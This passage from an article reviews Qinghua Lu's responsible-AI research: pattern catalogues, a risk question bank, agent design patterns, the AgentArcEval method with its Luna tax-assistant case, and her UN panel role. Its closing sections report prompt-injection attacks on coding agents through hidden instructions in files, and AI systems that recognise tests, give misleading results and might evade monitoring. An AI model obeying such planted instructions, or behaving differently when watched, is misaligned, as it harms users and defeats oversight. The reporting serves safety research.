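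The exercise also exposed gaps in the catalogue, and the team identified two new patterns, both for evaluating a chatbot's performance. Lu and colleagues concluded that they had demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness, but they reported no measurements of how many additional problems developers found with the patterns, how much extra work the patterns required, or whether customers received better answers. The people who matched the patterns to the risks had also helped to write the catalogue, so the study does not show that an ordinary development team could do the same.

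Outside research suggests that the underlying problem persisted. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), by researchers in Gothenburg, drew on interviews with seven practitioners, a survey of 51 and a check of the results with four industry experts. They found that practitioners still lacked operational frameworks and resources, and that ethical decision-making had not become part of the software life cycle. The study did not evaluate Lu's catalogue, which may provide the guidance these practitioners needed. They might not have known about it or used it, but that explanation fits poorly with the claim in CSIRO's staff profile of Lu that industry uses the catalogue widely.

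### The Question Bank and the book

A pattern is useful only to a team that knows it has a problem. To help teams find problems, *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) presents a companion tool, a bank of questions for assessing AI risk. Lu's colleague Sung Une Lee was first author, and the team included Lu, Zhu and Whittle. They built the first version by extracting 382 questions from five existing frameworks and combining those on similar topics, which left 293.

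*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) revised the set and added questions based on the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The new version has 245 questions in 26 categories, arranged under Australia's eight principles. CSIRO lists the paper as published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026.

The questions have three levels, so that an executive does not have to answer all 245. On explainability, for instance, they become progressively more technical:

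1. An executive considers whether all users can understand the outcome.
2. A manager considers whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start.
3. A developer considers whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job.

Lee and colleagues tried the question bank on eight research projects at a national research organisation in Australia, in fields such as food, health and energy. They chose three to five questions per principle for a first round of 90-minute interviews, and held more detailed interviews a few months later. They rated each risk by impact and probability on a three-by-three grid. Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what.

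The best evidence that the questions helped comes from a drug discovery project, whose leader had not considered who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories until the interviewers asked. This is stronger evidence than the chatbot study provided, because someone outside the research team learned of a risk. However, the study did not compare these interviews with ones by an experienced assessor working without the question bank, who might have asked the same thing. It also did not test whether the catalogue's patterns reduce risks once they are found.

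Participants complained that there were sometimes too many questions and that some did not apply to early-stage projects. The team responded by assigning each question to a stage of development. A more basic weakness is that most questions have yes-or-no answers, which Lee and colleagues recognised can encourage people to tick boxes. In a later project on AI for investors, which involved 28 companies, the team selected 42 questions and added measurements. For example, it paired a question about whether a company reports serious AI incidents with the number the company had reported. That number still needs interpretation, since a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

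Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu also wrote a book for practitioners, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, which Addison-Wesley published in 2023. According to CSIRO, it ranked third among Amazon's AI best-sellers. The ranking is evidence of interest in the subject, but it doesn't show how readers used the advice.

### Use by Australian governments

CSIRO says that the national framework for the assurance of AI in government adopted the catalogue, and that the state of New South Wales (NSW) adopted an adapted version of the Question Bank. The documents support only a weaker form of the first claim and do not confirm the second.

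The national framework of June 2024 sets out practices for federal, state and territory governments under the same eight principles. The Australian Government lists the catalogue among six publications that, along with governments' existing practices, informed the framework. Some of the advice is similar. For instance, governments should be ready to disengage an AI system quickly when they find a problem they cannot resolve, and the catalogue has a pattern for switching off an AI component. But the framework does not attribute individual practices to the catalogue or require agencies to use it. It gives more space to Zowghi and da Rimini's diversity guidelines, which have their own feature box. In separate guidance for a pilot of AI assurance in federal agencies, the Australian Government includes the catalogue among resources that staff may wish to consult.

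The NSW claim is harder to assess because the state's 2022 framework was one of the five sources for the Question Bank. Similar questions in a later NSW framework would not by themselves show that the state had borrowed from the bank.

GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* and CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* both confirm that Data61 helped with the state's redesigned framework. According to CSIRO, the NSW Government led the work and developed the core idea, while Data61 refined the logic and scoring and tested the result. The framework separates risks that come with a task, such as irreversible harm to a patient, from risks that depend on design choices, such as letting the system act without human approval. Officials answer a few yes-or-no questions about the context, and their answers determine which further questions they see.

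CSIRO does not mention the Question Bank in this account. It says the designers asked about the underlying conditions that create risk and avoided questions of the form "Have you used X safeguard?" Many of the bank's questions ask about safeguards, such as whether a team has set up mechanisms for auditing its system. The state may still have adapted some of the bank's material, but the redesign did more than shorten it.

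Data61's tests of the NSW framework were also larger than those of the catalogue or the bank. The team ran the framework's logic on more than 2,400 examples of AI use and found that it consistently picked out the high-risk ones. Twenty of these were reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from NSW government projects, the EU's AI Act and records of past incidents. The full set shows how the logic behaves across many combinations of answers, but only those 20 directly test whether it assigns the right level of risk.

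## AI agents, safety testing and her present posts

In most of the systems Lu had previously studied, developers decided in advance what each part would do. In an *AI agent*, some of those decisions are left to a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The user states a goal, and the model breaks it into steps, picks tools for each step and revises the plan as results come in.

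The developer of an ordinary travel-booking program decides in advance that it will search for flights, show the prices and take the payment, in that order. An agent told to get someone to Perth by Monday for under $600 chooses its own steps, and might compare trains, email a hotel or buy a nonrefundable ticket. No one can review those steps beforehand, because they do not exist until the request arrives.

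*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changes an architect's work. The agent generates many of its own requirements while it runs. It also makes trade-offs that a designer used to make, such as cost against convenience, and it may keep changing after release. The architect can still set limits on the agent, such as a spending cap or a safe mode to fall back on. Components that enforce such limits are called *guardrails*, and the paper describes guardrail design as the "principal architectural control point". Lu had taken a similar approach to cloud APIs and blockchains.

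### Patterns for building agents

Lu's group again began by collecting patterns. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, a team that included Lu, reviewed 57 studies of agents, mostly academic, and then searched company websites and product documents for examples in use. They extracted 18 patterns, which the *Journal of Systems and Software* published in 2025. Many of the patterns are alternative answers to the same design question:

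| Design question | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| How does the agent learn the goal? | From what the user types, or also from cameras and screenshots | Simplicity against fuller context |
| How often does it query the model for a plan? | Once, or at every step | Cost against explainability |
| How many routes does it plan? | One, or several for the user to choose from | Speed against fit with the user's preferences |
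| Who checks the plan? | The agent itself, another agent, or a person | Cost against independence |
| How do several agents reach a decision? | By vote, by assigned role, or by debate | Depends on the scheme; all add communication |

In the *cross-reflection* pattern, one agent checks another's plan. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database, and its plan deletes the old copy before testing the new one. A second agent reviews the plan and the first agent's logged reasoning, spots the error and suggests testing the new copy first. The first agent revises the plan, and the exchange can continue until the second agent approves it.

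Checking matters because errors accumulate over a long plan. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan is right only about 60% of the time. A reviewer that catches and corrects half the errors raises each step to 97.5% and the whole plan to about 78%. These figures are illustrative and assume the reviewer never spoils a correct step.

Liu and colleagues listed several drawbacks: the result depends on the reviewer's ability, each review takes time and money, and responsibility is harder to determine if bad advice causes harm. A reviewer built on the same model may also miss the same problems as the first agent. The catalogue's entry on voting cites an experiment with 24 urban projects in which AI voters tended to make uniform choices, while people's preferences varied. If agents agree because they share a bias, adding more of them does little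 to correct it.

Self-checking uses fewer resources, but an agent that made a mistake may be unable to recognise it. A human reviewer can object to a plan that two agents would both accept, though people may give vague or skewed feedback. The catalogue helps an architect compare these options. It cites working examples of cross-reflection, including a simulated software company in which tester agents report bugs to programmer agents, but gives no figures for how many errors a reviewer removes.

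### A method for judging an agent's architecture

After choosing its patterns, a team still needs to evaluate the resulting design. Software architects have long used the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to test a design on paper against situations it will have to handle. *AgentArcEval* adapts ATAM to agents. Rick Kazman of the University of Hawaii, who helped create ATAM, was a co-author of the paper. CSIRO lists the journal version as published in 2026.

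The team searched for earlier evaluation methods, narrowed 1,080 results to 119 studies, and concluded that none suited agents without changes. Its own method has ten steps:

1. Establish the agent's goals with the people responsible for it.
2. Review the laws, standards and policies that apply.
3. Turn both into requirements for quality and for guardrails.
4. Review the existing architecture.
5. Write scenarios the agent will have to handle.
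6. Rank them by importance and risk.
7. Analyse how well the architecture copes with each scenario.
8. Improve the design.
9. Monitor the running agent for new risks.
10. Update the scenarios as the agent changes, then repeat the analysis.

Each scenario has six parts: who or what causes an event, the event itself, the part of the agent it affects, the surrounding conditions, the desired response, and a measure of success. To help with the fifth step, Lu and colleagues wrote one general scenario for each of eleven quality attributes, including privacy, safety and contestability. They included only situations that had occurred in a deployed agent.

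### The tax assistant Luna

The case study was Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the tax office's legal database. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reviewers worked with Luna's architects, developers and product managers, and used Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard to identify the governance requirements. They chose seven of the eleven attributes and set a target for each.

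| Attribute | Priority | Target | Main change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | 95% accuracy and 95% correct references | Better retrieval of tax rulings |
| Transparency | High | 95% of users understand the explanation | List all legal sources and the model version |
| Contestability | High | All challenges resolved within 48 hours | Track each challenge to its resolution |
| Privacy | High | 99% of sensitive data filtered | Extend filtering from the user's prompt to all components |
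| Adaptability | Medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | Add a memory for feedback |
| Efficiency | Medium | Under one second for a repeated question | Check for an earlier answer first |
| Observability | Medium | All queries, responses and feedback logged | Add a logging layer across the system |

The percentages are targets, and the study does not report whether Luna met them. Some are also less strict than they look. If 95% of references are correct, an answer that cites five will have all five correct only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The contestability target measures how quickly experts settle a challenge but omits the general scenario's other measure, how many challenges lead to a meaningful correction.

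The reviewers found no support in the old design for adaptability, efficiency or observability. They also found a weakness in how Luna searched for rulings. Luna stored each ruling's web page as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and looked for embeddings close to the user's question. If a page covered one question about a rental property and another about superannuation, its single embedding would blend the two and match neither well. The reviewers decided to store each question separately, and to have a language model re-rank the search results before Luna wrote its answer.

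The team accepted the cost and delay of re-ranking for the sake of accuracy. It rejected other improvements as too expensive, including sending several versions of each question to the model. It also chose to collect new rulings weekly instead of daily. One benefit of the method is that a team must state such choices and the reasons for them.

One of the choices shows how efficiency can conflict with accuracy. To save time, Luna would reuse an earlier answer after checking it against current law. But under the accuracy requirement, the team had decided to collect the legislation only once, because it had seen no updates since. If parliament then amended the law and nobody collected it again, Luna would check an old answer against an old statute and find no problem.

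Lu and colleagues concluded from the case study that the method was useful. The case study shows that a structured review can find gaps in a working product and lead to specific changes. However, two of the paper's authors worked at Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna, and no second team reviewed the same design with ordinary ATAM. An experienced architect might have noticed the missing logs without a new method.

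Luna was also an easy test for a method meant for systems that choose their own steps, because its designers had already set the main sequence of breaking down the question, searching the legislation and then searching the rulings. The case study covered the method's first eight steps but did not report a round of runtime monitoring and re-evaluation, the part that deals most directly with agents that change after release.

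### Guardrails, verification and advisory work

Other recent publications on Lu's CSIRO profile extend the same work. In a 2025 paper, Lu, Md Shamsujjoha and colleagues arrange an agent's guardrails in layers. The paper is named after the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which a hazard gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. *Engineering AI Systems*, a 2025 book Lu wrote with Len Bass, Ingo Weber and Liming Zhu, covers AI system architecture and DevOps, the practice of treating development and operation as one continuous job.

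In 2026 Lu gave a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering on the move from "software-centric" to "AIware-centric" systems (*AIware* is software built around AI models). That year she also co-wrote an *IEEE Software* article calling for "verification-first" engineering of such systems. *AgentArcEval*, which she also co-wrote, is the fullest statement of her position on agents. It argues that developers need to monitor an agent's behaviour and re-evaluate its architecture while it is in use, because checks before release are not enough.

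CSIRO also credits Lu with contributions to Australia's AI safety standards, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study and test AI. CSIRO does not specify what she did for each. The Luna review does show her applying one Australian standard, whose call for a way to challenge an AI system's decisions corresponds to Luna's 48-hour target.

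### Present posts and the end of Data61 as a separate unit

CSIRO lists Lu as a group leader and senior principal research scientist, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists her as a research director there. Liming Zhu holds that title at CSIRO. Lu may have held it at another time, or the UN may have described her role loosely. CSIRO's titles are safer to use because it is her employer and its description is more specific.

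Lu's organisation, Data61, was formed in a merger after the Australian Government announced in 2014 that it would stop funding NICTA. Its director, Jon Whittle, who co-authored much of the responsible AI work with Lu, left CSIRO in November 2025, at the same time as the head of CSIRO's manufacturing unit. Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* reported that both had resigned amid job cuts.

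CSIRO then decided to merge the two units. According to InnovationAUS's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026), the units had lost more than 100 staff over two years of financial pressure, and the merger ended Data61 as a standalone research group. CSIRO (2026) said the merger would increase both units' impact. It named the combined unit CSIRO Technology and said it would phase out the Data61 brand gradually, so papers from this period may still carry the Data61 name.

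### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for governments. Its reports may inform but not prescribe policy. The UN invited candidates in October. According to the policy institute IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026.

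More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN office for digital technologies reviewed them. The General Assembly then appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions; the United States and Paraguay voted against. The term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Lu does not represent CSIRO or the Australian Government.

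Lu leads the panel's Working Group 4, on security, systems and environmental implications. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings about three months later in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). One section of the report covers the same subject as her group. All 40 members are the report's authors, and they affirmed broad agreement without each having to endorse every point, so the findings below are the panel's and not necessarily Lu's.

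The security findings begin with agents, which an attacker can hijack through the material they read, for example by hiding an instruction to send out passwords in a file that a coding agent will open. The panel cites success rates of up to 84% for attacks on widely used coding agents, which is the highest documented figure rather than a typical one.

AI can also find weaknesses in other software, which can help defenders repair it and attackers break into it. In tests in spring 2026, advanced models discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from such models, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, the best models reproduced 83.1% of known flaws, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Because these flaws were already known, the OpenBSD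 and Firefox results are better evidence that AI can discover new ones.

The panel found that AI's environmental burden falls disproportionately on the global South. This burden includes growing energy and water use, emissions, demand for critical minerals and electronic waste. More efficient systems may not reduce the total burden if people respond by using them more.

The panel also said that no one has yet solved the problem of ensuring that agents behave as intended, do not deceive the people testing them, and remain under control. It suggested that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce the risks by preventing a race to the bottom. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio went further in his own statement, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Lu's role on the panel does not show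 that she shares his view.

Some of the panel's conclusions match arguments in Lu's published work. In its governance section, the panel says evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. Lu and her colleagues had argued for considering whole systems since at least 2022, though the similarity does not show that the panel took the idea from her.

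The panel also warns that leading AI systems are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and to produce misleading results, which is a problem for the methods she has helped to develop. An agent could pass every scenario before release and then behave differently in use. Monitoring it during use would give developers another chance to catch this, provided that the agent cannot also recognise and evade the monitoring.
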